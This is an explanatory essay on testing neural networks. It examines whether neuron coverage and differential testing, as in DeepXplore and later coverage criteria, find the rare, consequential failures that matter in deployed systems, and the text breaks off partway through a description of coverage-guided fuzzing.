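# Whether neuron coverage and differential testing find the failures that matter in deployed AI systems

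## Why ordinary test sets miss rare failures

Neuron coverage and differential testing are two techniques for finding errors in neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition, self-driving cars and chatbots. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Differential testing means running several systems built for the same task on the same input and treating disagreement as evidence of an error. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tool that combines the two to search unusual inputs for failures, meaning wrong outputs or harmful actions, without needing a person to label the inputs. Researchers have since disputed whether the failures such tools find are the ones that matter in deployed systems.

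### Neurons, labels and test sets

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. The output is called the neuron's activation. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For example, if a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 1 and has weights of 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2, so it outputs 0 and has no influence on later layers. If the second input were 0.1, the sum would be 0.7, so the neuron would output 0.7.

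During training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Each example usually carries a label, such as "pedestrian" or "malware", which is the correct answer as a person judged it. Pei and colleagues write that the resulting rules are mostly unknown even to the network's developers. A tester therefore can't find faults by reading through the program, and has to run it and check its outputs.

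*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls the standard way to evaluate models a trick: split the data randomly in two, let developers do whatever they like with the training part, and rank the models on the other part, the test set. The score is typically accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model's output matches the label. Because the split is random, the test examples resemble the training examples, and accuracy gives a decent estimate of how often the model will be right on more data of the same kind.

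Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, observe that machine-learning researchers test a model to estimate and improve its predictions, while software testers examine the behaviour of a whole system, including its robustness and reliability, to find faults. An engineer can have an accurate estimate of a model's average performance and still know almost nothing about where the system fails.

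How little it tells depends on how rare the breaking point is. Say a dangerous situation makes up one input in 100,000, and the test set holds 10,000 examples drawn independently from the same source. Each draw misses the situation with probability 0.99999, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

If a situation occurs once in every 100,000 inputs, a random test set of 10,000 has about a nine in ten chance of containing no example of it. The model could then fail in that situation every time without lowering its test accuracy. Testers would need roughly 300,000 labelled inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including even one example. When a set of 10,000 does include one, getting it wrong lowers the accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, which few people would notice. But a deployed system that handles a million inputs a day encounters the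 situation about ten times a day.

This calculation applies even when the test data are sound and the world has not changed since someone collected them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the models behind chatbots in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Even if the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, this difference in scale is enough to hide a failure. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries has about a 1 per cent chance of failing during an evaluation of 1,000 queries, but is almost certain to fail at least once over a million.

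Pei and colleagues describe two road accidents involving situations that, they write, were missing from each company's test set. A Google self-driving car hit a bus because it expected the bus to yield under a rare set of conditions. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer because the system failed to recognise the white trailer as an obstacle against a bright sky.

Companies do deliberately collect rare situations, but finding them takes a lot of driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, contains 4,021 driving segments, about twelve hours in all, of situations that occur less than 0.03 per cent of the time. If that figure is a share of driving time, finding twelve hours of them takes at least 40,000 hours of ordinary driving. Even a frequency of 0.03 per cent is thirty times that of the one-in-100,000 case above. Deliberate collection also favours problems that somebody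 already thought to look for.

### Rare and consequential

An input is rare if it seldom occurs, and consequential if much harm follows when the system gets it wrong. These properties are easy to confuse, especially in driving, where they often coincide. According to *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026), severe accidents tend to concentrate in hazardous scenarios that make up an extremely small proportion of natural driving data.

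But how rare a failure is doesn't determine how much harm it does. A photo-sorting program that files a picture of a clown under "cars" has failed on a rare input without hurting anyone. A driver-assistance system that brakes slightly too late at every junction injures people through a constant failure. Most of the work on neuron coverage is motivated by concern about rare consequential failures, which happen on inputs that seldom occur in use but do serious harm when they do.

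Accuracy on a random test set weights each input by its frequency and ignores how much harm a failure would cause. A tool that generates strange inputs may also ignore harm, while giving too much weight to rare inputs. It can produce thousands of failures on inputs that hardly ever occur, and all of them may be trivial. So a method can be good at finding rare failures but bad at finding harmful ones, or the reverse, and the number of failures alone doesn't show which is the case.

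Failure counts from driving benchmarks can be hard to interpret. The CARLA Leaderboard ranks driving systems in a simulator. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it adds up failures from critical and non-critical test cases with no explanation of how the mix relates to real-world frequencies, and it includes many failures that the tested vehicle did not cause. The same paper criticises an evaluation in which only four scenarios were distinct. Another 48 differed from those four only in objects that had no bearing on the vehicle's driving policy, so an evaluation like this can count the same failure many times.

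Some recent evaluations of language models keep the two quantities separate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites Bloom, which measures the frequency and severity of a behaviour across generated scenarios, and XGUARD, which grades unsafe responses by severity. Grading severity helps measure harm, but it doesn't change the arithmetic above, because a failure has to appear in testing before it can be graded.

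### Two ideas from software testing

Programmers faced rare failures long before neural networks were widely used, and one of their responses was to measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. *Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 1963 publication by Miller and Maloney. The idea rests only on the fact that tests can't check code they don't run.

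Pei and colleagues describe a program whose bug appears only when the input is 0xdeadbeef, a particular 32-bit number. A random 32-bit input hits that value about once in 4.3 billion tries. But a coverage report lists the unexecuted branch after the first run, and a tester can then work out which input leads there. Coverage is attractive to anyone who worries about rare events because it shows which code is untested, however rarely inputs reach that code.

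Established coverage measures treat every statement as equally important, as Ivanković and colleagues note in writing about Google's codebase. The median code change there arrives for review with more than 90 per cent of its lines covered, yet some critical code still goes untested. Their remedy directs developers to uncovered code that resembles either well-tested code or code that runs often in production. This is sensible, but the second signal favours code that is commonly used, so it would not obviously lead anyone to a rare consequential failure.

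Code coverage also doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. A network performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, and its learned rules are stored in its weights. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. They therefore proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed statements.

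The other borrowed idea is differential testing, which McKeeman (1998) described in *Differential Testing for Software* and developed while testing compilers at the computer maker Digital. (A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run.) He generated C programs automatically and gave each one to several compilers. If one compiler's version of a program produced a different result from the others, he had found a possible bug. Most tests produced no difference, but McKeeman saw the method as trading computer cycles for human effort, since the computer could run millions of tests and a person had to look only at the few that did produce one.

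The effort lies in deciding whether an output is right. Testers call whatever makes that decision a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. An oracle may be a human label, a rule, or a comparison with other systems. Ordinary test sets use labels, which take a lot of work to produce. Some cases can be hard to label at all. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional will have trouble telling whether a file is malicious without executing it.

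Barr and colleagues define an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", that always gives the right answer, but say nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Every oracle that testers use is a substitute. Disagreement between programs is a substitute that takes little effort to use, but it has known defects. McKeeman warned that two C compilers may differ and both be correct, since the C standard leaves some choices open.

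### What a test has to get right

McKeeman's work on compilers shows how a test can run without revealing much. He graded his generated programs on seven levels. The lowest level consisted of random strings of characters, which rarely got past the lexer, the part of a compiler that divides text into words and symbols, and so rarely exposed bugs in later stages. Programs with correct syntax and types got further, and only then did comparing compilers start to yield interesting results.

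McKeeman then had to persuade the developers to care. They told him "Nobody would do that" and "That error is not important," and he granted that such complaints had a substantial basis. The first complaint is about the use distribution, which is the set of inputs a deployed system receives, each weighted by how often it occurs, while the second is about harm. McKeeman intended his top level of test quality partly to address the first complaint. He wanted the generated programs to resemble real ones so that developers would take an interest in the results.

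Software researchers have a formal account of how a test can run faulty code and still miss the failure. It rests on three terms, which Johnson's university lecture slides, *Chapter 1 & 2 Highlights*, define. A fault is a defect in the program, an error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is incorrect behaviour visible from outside. To expose a fault, a test must reach the faulty code and make the program's state incorrect. The incorrect state must then spread to something the test can observe, and the test must check it.

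*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives an example of a test that runs faulty code without detecting the fault. A customer with 10 in a wallet pays 10 for a month's subscription, which should leave the wallet empty and the membership active. The researchers change one comparison so that the program cancels memberships when the wallet is at zero, rather than only below zero. The test runs the changed line, and the membership wrongly becomes inactive and is still inactive when the run ends. The test passes because it checks the payment and the wallet but not the membership.

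Du and colleagues then studied more than 1.1 million test runs on programs with artificial faults of this sort. When the altered code ran, it corrupted the program's state 64.3 to 94.1 per cent of the time, and 84.9 to 92.6 per cent of those corruptions lasted until the test ended. Noticeably fewer caused a test to fail. In these programs, tests often executed a fault without detecting it because they lacked an adequate oracle.

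A similar chain of conditions applies to a neural network in use. The tests must reach an input on which the network fails, that input must be one that could occur in use, and the oracle must recognise the output as a failure. The same input must meet all three conditions, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. Neuron coverage is meant to help tests reach such inputs, and differential testing is meant to supply an oracle. Neither on its own shows whether an input could occur in use, and neither accounts for how much harm a failure would cause.

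Engineers also have to decide when to stop testing. Even if they fix every real failure the tests find, they still need to know the residual failure probability, which is the chance that the system fails on its next input in use after testing has ended. They can't get that number from a list of repaired failures. The following sections cover reach, realism, the oracle, and estimating the residual failure probability, in that order.

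## How DeepXplore combines coverage with disagreement

DeepXplore starts from ordinary unlabelled inputs, such as photographs or PDF files, which Pei and colleagues call seeds. It alters each seed step by step until the models under test disagree about it, at which point the altered seed is a difference-inducing input. While altering a seed, DeepXplore also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive, which is meant to push the search towards behaviour those tests missed.

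DeepXplore argues for combining coverage with disagreement because high coverage alone might expose few errors, while a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same underlying fault. The case for adding coverage therefore depends largely on whether it makes the failures more varied.

### Which neurons count as active

Let N be the set of neurons in a network, T the set of test inputs, and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x. For a threshold t, the neuron coverage of T is

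NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set. The formula printed in 2017 has the symbol for "for all x" in place of "for at least one x". This is a slip. When Pei and colleagues describe their measurements, they count a neuron as covered if at least one input takes it over the threshold. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same definition.

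In an example from the original paper, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons at a threshold of 0, so coverage is 0.625. Suppose a second picture activates six neurons, including four that the car activated. Together, the two pictures activate seven neurons, so coverage rises to 0.875. The printed formula would instead count only the four shared neurons, so coverage would fall to 0.5, and adding more tests could not raise it.

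Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t, so a coverage figure means little unless t is given. Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, rebuilt DeepXplore and measured coverage at several thresholds while generating ten difference-inducing inputs. On networks that classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, coverage fell from 95.1 per cent at a threshold of 0.001 to zero at the highest threshold they tried.

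Using one threshold for a whole network also requires outputs on a common scale. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit, while the neurons in a classifier's last layer usually produce numbers between 0 and 1. DeepXplore deals with this by rescaling the outputs in each layer, separately for each input:

scaled output = (output − lowest in the layer) / (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer)

Suppose a layer of four neurons produces 0, 2, 4 and 10 on one input. The scaled outputs are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, so at a threshold of 0.5 only the last neuron counts as active. On another input, the layer produces 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which scale to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The third neuron counts as active here with an output of 0.4, although it did not with an output of 4 on the first input.

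*DeepGauge* (2018), which proposed finer-grained coverage criteria, objects that the threshold means different things for different inputs. The scaling also always sets the highest output in a layer to 1 (unless all the outputs are equal), so that neuron passes any threshold below 1 even when the whole layer barely responds. *DeepGauge* also reports that this kind of coverage was almost the same for ordinary test images and for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. This result counts against a measure meant to lead testers to errors.

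Coverage also depends on what counts as a neuron. Networks that process images contain convolutional layers, in which a small pattern detector slides across the picture and produces a number at each position. MathWorks' *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks* (2022), a public tool based on DeepXplore, averages those numbers before applying the threshold. Such averaging would explain why the smallest digit-reading network in the DeepXplore experiments has only 52 neurons. It also means that a detector may respond strongly to something small in one corner and still count as inactive, because its average is low.

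### The three parts of the objective

Suppose several models all classify a seed as "car". DeepXplore picks one of them at random, model j, and looks for an altered version of the picture on which that model departs from the rest. Let c be the class "car" and F_k(x)[c] the confidence that model k assigns to it, a number between 0 and 1. The program tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

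objective(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

The first term sums the other models' confidence in "car", which the search is meant to keep high. The formula then subtracts model j's confidence in "car", multiplied by a weight λ₁, so lowering that confidence increases the total. The last term, which covers coverage, adds f_n(x), the output of a neuron n that no saved test has yet activated, multiplied by a weight λ₂, so raising that output also increases the total. The user chooses both weights.

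In an invented example, three models classify a picture as "car" with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. DeepXplore has picked the third model, λ₁ is 1, and we ignore the coverage term. The objective is 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.92 = 0.93. If darkening the picture changes the confidences to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, the objective rises to 1.45, and the third model has probably switched to another class.

The formula does not include the correct answer, so its value rises as model j moves away from predicting "car", whether or not the altered picture still shows one. In principle, model j could be the only model that is right. The formula also has no term for how often a failure would occur or how much harm it would do, so any connection with rare, consequential failures has to come from the choice of seeds and permitted changes.

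Covering neurons and finding disagreements also compete. In the 2019 version of the paper, Pei and colleagues explain that a larger λ₂ puts more of the effort into covering neurons and yields fewer difference-inducing inputs.

### The search loop

The program improves the objective by gradient ascent. For an image, the gradient has one number per pixel, which is how quickly the objective would rise if that pixel's value increased. Training a network involves a very similar calculation, but DeepXplore adjusts the example instead of the weights. It needs the weights of every model in the comparison to do this, so a carmaker couldn't use it to check its own system against a rival's if the rival keeps its weights secret.

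The loop runs as follows:

1. Take the next seed, note the class c that the models give it, and choose one model at random as the one to turn.
2. Choose a neuron that is still inactive in each model, and compute the gradient of the objective.
3. Adjust the gradient so that the change will respect the rules for this kind of input.
4. Add the adjusted gradient, multiplied by a step size, to the input.
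5. If the chosen model now gives a different class from the others, save the input, record which neurons it activated, and return to step 1. If not, return to step 2.

The program stops when coverage reaches a target the user sets. In the printed algorithm, it leaves a seed only after finding a difference, but in the real runs it must have skipped some seeds, since 2,000 seeds often yielded fewer than 2,000 differences. The program updates its record of activated neurons only when it saves an input, so neurons that activate only in intermediate inputs don't count toward coverage.

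Without the rules in step 3, the gradient could change any pixel in any direction and produce pictures that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues wrote three rules for images. The first allows only changes in lighting, made by adding or subtracting the same amount at every pixel. The second confines changes to one small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens. The third allows only darkening in many tiny patches, to imitate dirt on the lens.

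The lighting rule averages the gradient over the whole picture, which discards most of the gradient's information. It brightens the picture if the average is positive and darkens it otherwise, so the search can only vary overall brightness. A tester could explore much the same range by trying different brightness settings, without access to the models' weights.

For Android apps, the program may change only the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. It may add entries but not delete them, so that the app's code stays the same and no function stops working for lack of a permission. In one case, a detector classified a malicious app as harmless after additions that included a Bluetooth entry. For PDF files, the researchers followed earlier rules on which measured features may only increase, which may increase or decrease, and which must not change. One altered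 malicious file that passed as harmless had its size feature raised from 1 to 34.

Pei and colleagues discussed these choices with Foretellix, a company that makes tools for testing automated vehicles, which described the discussion in its blog post *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017). The researchers had also tried starting from random noise, and the program found disagreements there too, but the images didn't look real. They conceded that their image rules were inflexible and said they chose them because gradients can guide such changes efficiently, but not rotations or flips. The rules therefore reflect what was easy to compute as well as what happens on roads.

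### Fifteen models and what the search found

The experiments covered three models for each of five datasets. The fifteen models have about 132,000 neurons in total. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the driving data come from a competition run by the online school Udacity, in which models predict a steering angle from a view through the windscreen. The figures below come from Pei and colleagues' paper and conference slides. Neuron coverage is for ten random test inputs at a threshold of 0.75, and the last column is the average over the three models.

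| Dataset | Task | Neurons per model | Coverage from ten random inputs | Differences found from 2,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Read handwritten digits | 52 to 268 | 25.7 to 33.1% | 1,289 |
| ImageNet | Classify photographs | 14,888 to 94,059 | 0.3 to 1.5% | 1,980 |
| Driving | Predict steering angle | 844 to 1,560 | 2.5 to 3.9% | 1,839 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal | Detect malicious PDFs | 402 to 802 | 17.3 to 19.8% | 1,048 |
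| Drebin | Detect malicious Android apps | 102 to 402 | 10 to 28.6% | 2,000 |

Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore, running on a laptop, took less than a second on average to generate a test input that exposed incorrect behaviour. That is impressive for models that scored well on ordinary tests, but DeepXplore counted disagreements between models. The researchers treated these as errors partly because they thought separately built models were unlikely to all make the same mistake.

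In DeepXplore's best-known example, a driving model correctly steered left on an image of a road with a guardrail, but steered right on a slightly darker version. The researchers describe the car as crashing into the guardrail, but the test only computed steering angles from still images, and no vehicle moved, even in simulation. Foretellix noted that a real car would have other safety software around the network, which might or might not catch the mistake. Pei and colleagues agreed and added that this software should be tested too.

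The researchers offered several arguments that neuron coverage is a good measure of thorough testing, starting with a comparison to code coverage. Ten random inputs ran 100 per cent of the code for every model, while neuron coverage never exceeded 34 per cent. This supports the earlier criticism of code coverage, but it is much weaker evidence for neuron coverage, because almost any quantity that varies from one input to the next would pass the same test.

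DeepXplore also compares pairs of digit images in a network of 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, and images of two different digits shared 45.9. Activation therefore depends on what the image shows, which supports the idea that different neurons respond to different features. But a network that tells digits apart has to process them differently somewhere, and the comparison didn't involve failures, so it doesn't show whether failures are more common among inputs that activate new neurons.

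The DeepXplore paper then compares the tool's tests with the same number of random test inputs, equal to 1 per cent of each original test set. DeepXplore covered 34.4 per cent more neurons than the random inputs and 33.2 per cent more than adversarial examples. This mainly confirms that the search works as designed, since DeepXplore explicitly searches for inactive neurons and the other methods do not.

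The conference slides report larger rises in neuron coverage, such as from 1 to 69 per cent on ImageNet and from 30.5 to 70 per cent on MNIST. The starting figures match the averages for ten random inputs at a threshold of 0.75. If the final figures come from larger test sets, part of the rise is due to the number of tests. The 34.4 per cent figure is fairer to quote because it comes from comparing test sets of equal size.

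The researchers got a more practical result from retraining the models. They added generated digits to the 60,000 MNIST training images, 100 at a time, and labelled each new digit by a majority vote among the models, so nobody had to label them by hand. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 per cent more than with random or adversarial images. This is hard to reconcile with the 98.33 to 98.96 per cent accuracy they report elsewhere for the same three network designs on the standard test digits, which leaves at most 1.67 points to gain. A lead of 3 points would be possible if the random or adversarial images made the models worse, or if the researchers measured from a lower starting point or on harder digits.

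Majority voting can also produce wrong labels, since two wrong models outvote a right one. Gao and Han noticed that such votes were "not always correct" and gave each altered image the label of its seed instead. In their experiments, the program covered small areas of traffic sign photographs. Retraining on these images raised their weakest model's accuracy on them from 23.8 to 85.5 per cent, while adding the same number of unaltered images helped only slightly. So retraining can repair a weakness to a particular alteration, provided the labels are right. But neither team retrained on inputs from a search without the coverage term, so the gains could come entirely from the disagreements.

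### What the coverage term added

In one direct test of coverage, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on MNIST three times with the coverage term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it on. Switching it on raised neuron coverage by about one percentage point but reduced the number of differences found by between 10 and 14 per cent (from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658). The researchers' measure of diversity rose in all three cases.

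DeepXplore argues that finding fewer differences with the coverage term on is a good trade, because the differences are more varied and fewer of them repeat one root cause. It also argues that a raw count is a poor measure of quality, because a tester can multiply a single failure by making tiny changes to the image. The point about counts is right. The driving evaluation with 48 near-copies of four scenarios, described in the previous section, had this problem. So the drop in differences is not in itself evidence against coverage.

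DeepXplore measures diversity as the average distance between a generated image and its seed, where distance is the total change across all pixels. But this measures how far the images moved from their seeds, not how much they differ from one another. A thousand images that fail because they are much too dark would score higher than a thousand that fail for many different reasons after small changes.

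The lighting rule makes this worse. In their 2019 version, Pei and colleagues write that their image experiments used only this rule, except those that produced the sample pictures. If that includes this comparison, each generated digit is its seed with the same amount added to or subtracted from every pixel. Ignoring pixels that hit the limits of the scale, its distance from the seed is then that amount times the number of pixels. Higher "diversity" would mean that the program had brightened or darkened the digits more, which is weak evidence that it had found more kinds of fault.

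The same numbers may have a less favorable explanation. The coverage term could be pulling the input in a direction that does nothing to separate the models, so the search takes more steps and ends up further from the seed. The researchers' timings are consistent with this but don't prove it. When they raised λ₂ from 0.5 to 3, the time to the first difference rose from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds on MNIST, from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds on PDF files and from 6.14 to 6.83 seconds on Android apps.

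Gao and Han concluded from their timings that the search works best when the two weights are close to equal. However, nearly all the combinations they tried took between about 310 and 365 milliseconds, each averaged over roughly ten runs, and differences that small could easily be noise. Even if the differences are real, finding the first disagreement faster does not show whether later ones are more varied.

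DeepXplore can also reach full coverage quickly. On MNIST, it took an average of nine seeds and about seven seconds to activate every neuron outside the fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. After that, the coverage term has nothing left to increase. DeepXplore found more than a thousand disagreements per model from 2,000 MNIST seeds, and coverage can't help a tester choose among most of them.

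The PDF detectors' ordinary test set alone reached 100 per cent coverage at a threshold of 0.75, according to Pei and colleagues, although the models were only about 96 per cent accurate. A developer who stopped testing at full coverage would have stopped while the models still made known errors. The researchers acknowledged this limit, telling Foretellix that full neuron coverage "will not provide any guarantees about all possible bugs".

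Across the three MNIST comparisons, the runs with the coverage term found 280 fewer differences than the runs without it. A tester would lose nothing by missing these if they were all repeats, but if even a few were failures of a separate kind, the coverage term made the testing worse. The published numbers can't settle this because the researchers didn't sort the differences by cause and had no list of rare failures that a good search should find. Researchers could create such a list by planting faults on purpose, as Du and colleagues did with ordinary programs. Small networks would be enough for a first attempt, and this kind of research still uses them. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) measured neuron coverage on MNIST with a network from the LeNet family, which Pei and colleagues also used.

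In one of the original experiments, Pei and colleagues planted a fault by training one network on clean MNIST digits and another on a copy in which they had relabelled 30 per cent of the nines as ones. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the clean network classified as nines and the other as ones, then searched the training set for the digits most similar to those images. This identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled digits. It is a strong result for differential testing, but the researchers knew which confusion to look for and had a clean network to compare against. A developer searching for an unknown rare failure has neither advantage, and the experiment didn't test whether raising neuron coverage would make up for their absence.

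## Later coverage criteria and what each one counts

Plain neuron coverage counts each neuron only as active or inactive, so a tester may soon have nothing left to reach, as happened with DeepXplore's digit-reading networks. Researchers have since proposed many other coverage criteria, which are rules that list parts or states of a network to exercise and count how many a test suite has reached. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers on the subject and found three main uses: judging whether a test suite is thorough, generating new inputs, and choosing which unlabelled inputs are worth labelling.

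### Ranges, boundaries and rankings

*DeepGauge* kept the single neuron as the unit but divided its behaviour more finely. In k-multisection coverage, the tester runs the training data through the network, records the lowest and highest output of each neuron, and divides that range into k equal sections. Then

coverage = sections reached / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, so the range is divided into five equal sections. Four tests that produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 9 reach the sections 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and 8 to 10, which is 60 per cent of the neuron's sections. Under plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, the neuron would have been covered after the first test.

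With 1,000 sections per neuron, even the 52-neuron digit classifier from the DeepXplore experiments has 52,000 targets to cover. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that a criterion can also be too fine, so that it requires a huge number of inputs, many of which make the network decide in almost the same way.

*DeepGauge* also proposed counting outputs outside the training range. Boundary coverage gives each neuron two targets, one above its range and one below. In the example, an output of 12 would reach the upper target. A stricter version counts only the upper targets. Boundary coverage appeals to anyone looking for rare failures, because reaching a target puts the network in a state that training never produced. However, a ReLU neuron can't output less than 0, so if it output 0 even once in training, its lower target is unreachable. Many networks can therefore never reach full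 boundary coverage.

Random noise can also push a neuron outside its range. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) measured boundary coverage on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, that they had trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The 10,000 real test images covered no boundary targets, even though the network misclassified some of them. They also added faint random noise to 100,000 copies made from 100 of those images, and these copies covered 4.85 per cent of the targets.

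The last of these criteria ranks the neurons in each layer by output, so it needs no thresholds or training ranges. In top-k coverage, a neuron counts if its output is among the k highest in its layer on at least one test. If a layer of four neurons produces 0, 2, 4 and 10, only the last neuron counts when k is 1, and the last two count when k is 2. A variant counts the different combinations of top-ranked neurons across the whole network. This variant can quickly become useless. With k set to 10, Yuan and colleagues got 10,000 different combinations from 10,000 images, so the result only measured the number of images.

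### How one layer affects the next

None of these counts shows whether a neuron's activity makes any difference to the rest of the network. The aviation industry had a similar problem with ordinary software, and testers there use a rule called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the tests must show each condition affecting the decision independently. They illustrate it with a decision that is true when (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4:

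| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | true | false | false |
| B | true | false | true | true |
| C | false | false | true | false |
| D | false | true | true | true |

Tests A and B together make each condition, and the decision, both true and false. But they change all three conditions at once, so they don't show which one affected the decision. Adding tests C and D lets each condition be checked separately. B and C differ only in a > 3, C and D only in b = 0, and A and D only in c ≠ 4, and the decision changes within each pair.

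Youcheng Sun and colleagues adapted the rule to neural networks. Their sign-sign coverage counts pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two inputs cover a pair if both neurons switch between on and off from one input to the other, while no other neuron in the earlier layer does.

Huang and colleagues' survey includes a network small enough to work through the rule easily, with two inputs and three neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives each neuron's sum before ReLU sets negative values to zero.

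| Input | First hidden layer | Next layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, −2, 1 | 3, −2, 8 |
| (1, 0.5) | 4.5, −1, −0.5 | 9, 13.5, −4.5 |

In the first hidden layer, only the third neuron switches. In the next layer, the second neuron turns on and the third turns off. These two inputs therefore cover two of the nine possible pairs.

This comparison isolates one neuron's effect less well than the aviation version does, because the other neurons can change in value as long as they don't switch on or off. In this example, the first neuron's output rose from 1 to 4.5, and that rise alone would have turned on the second neuron in the next layer. A covered pair therefore doesn't prove that one neuron made the other switch.

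Three related criteria replace one or both switches with a change in value that the tester decides is significant, such as a doubling. All four criteria require pairs of inputs and have many targets to cover, since there are a million pairs of neurons between two neighbouring layers of 1,000. Yuan and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their experiments because modern networks have too many neurons for it to be feasible to compute.

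### Distance from the training data

An input can keep every neuron within its usual range and still produce a combination that never occurred in training. Two neurons that normally rise together might separate, for instance, with one high and the other low. Surprise coverage is meant to register such cases by comparing a whole layer's outputs with those from the training data. One version defines the surprise of an input x as

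surprise(x) = −log[ (1/|X|) Σ K(v(x) − v(xᵢ)) ]

where X is the set of training examples, v(x) is the list of the layer's outputs on x, and K is a function that is largest when two lists are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The sum runs over all the training examples xᵢ.

If a layer has a single neuron, three training examples gave outputs of 0, 1 and 2, and K(d) = e^(−d²/2), then a test with an output of 1 has a surprise of 0.30 and a test with an output of 5 has a surprise of 5.57. To measure coverage, the tester chooses an upper limit for surprise and divides the range below it into buckets. With ten buckets between 0 and 10, these tests fall in the first and the sixth. They fill two of the ten buckets, so coverage is 20 per cent. Huang and colleagues describe the aim as a test set that ranges from inputs similar to the training data to inputs very different from it.

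The count does not depend on why an input is surprising. A photograph taken in snow and one taken at night could be equally far from the training data and fall into the same bucket, so the second would add no coverage. Surprise can also be slow to compute, because some versions compare each new input with every training example. Yuan and colleagues needed more than 12 hours to score one set of ImageNet images this way, while some other criteria took minutes.

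### Decision paths and causal links

Xie and colleagues argue that nobody knew how the earlier counts related to the way a network reaches a decision. Their criterion, neuron path coverage, works backwards from the network's output for the class it chose, dividing that output among the neurons of each layer according to how much each contributed. In every layer, they keep the largest contributors until these account for more than a chosen fraction of the output. The neurons they keep form the input's critical decision path.

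The researchers extract these paths for the training data, group similar ones within each class, and merge each group into a typical path. They then compare a new input with the typical paths for the class that the network predicts. In each layer,

similarity = neurons on both paths / neurons on either path

If the new input's path uses neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some layer and a typical path uses 3, 4 and 5, they share two neurons out of five, so the similarity is 0.4. The criterion divides the range of possible similarities into buckets, and coverage is the share of all buckets that the tests have reached. With ten classes, four typical paths per class, five layers and 200 buckets for each layer of each path, there are 40,000 buckets. A second version also uses the size of the neurons' outputs along the path.

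Xie and colleagues tested whether the paths matter by setting neurons' outputs to zero. In one CIFAR-10 network, the paths contained an average of 17.9 per cent of the neurons in each layer. Zeroing those neurons changed every prediction, while zeroing all the others changed only 0.1 per cent. This is good evidence that the paths contain the neurons the network needs for its decisions. The method separated the neurons less well in a network trained on ten ImageNet classes. At the same setting, the paths contained 65.9 per cent of each layer, and zeroing the rest still changed 13.2 per cent of predictions.

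*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes another criterion, causal coverage, which uses tests of statistical independence to capture causal relationships between neurons. For example, if two independent neurons are each active on half of the inputs, they should be active together on about a quarter. If they are active together on 45 per cent, they are related. But an earlier neuron may be driving both, so a causal claim also requires checking whether the relation persists among inputs that activate the earlier neuron equally.

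### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing is a method of testing software by running it on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, two tools from 2018, apply it to neural networks and use coverage to decide which altered inputs to build on. A typical loop runs as follows:

1. Pick an input from a pool of seeds.
2. Alter it at random, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening an image.
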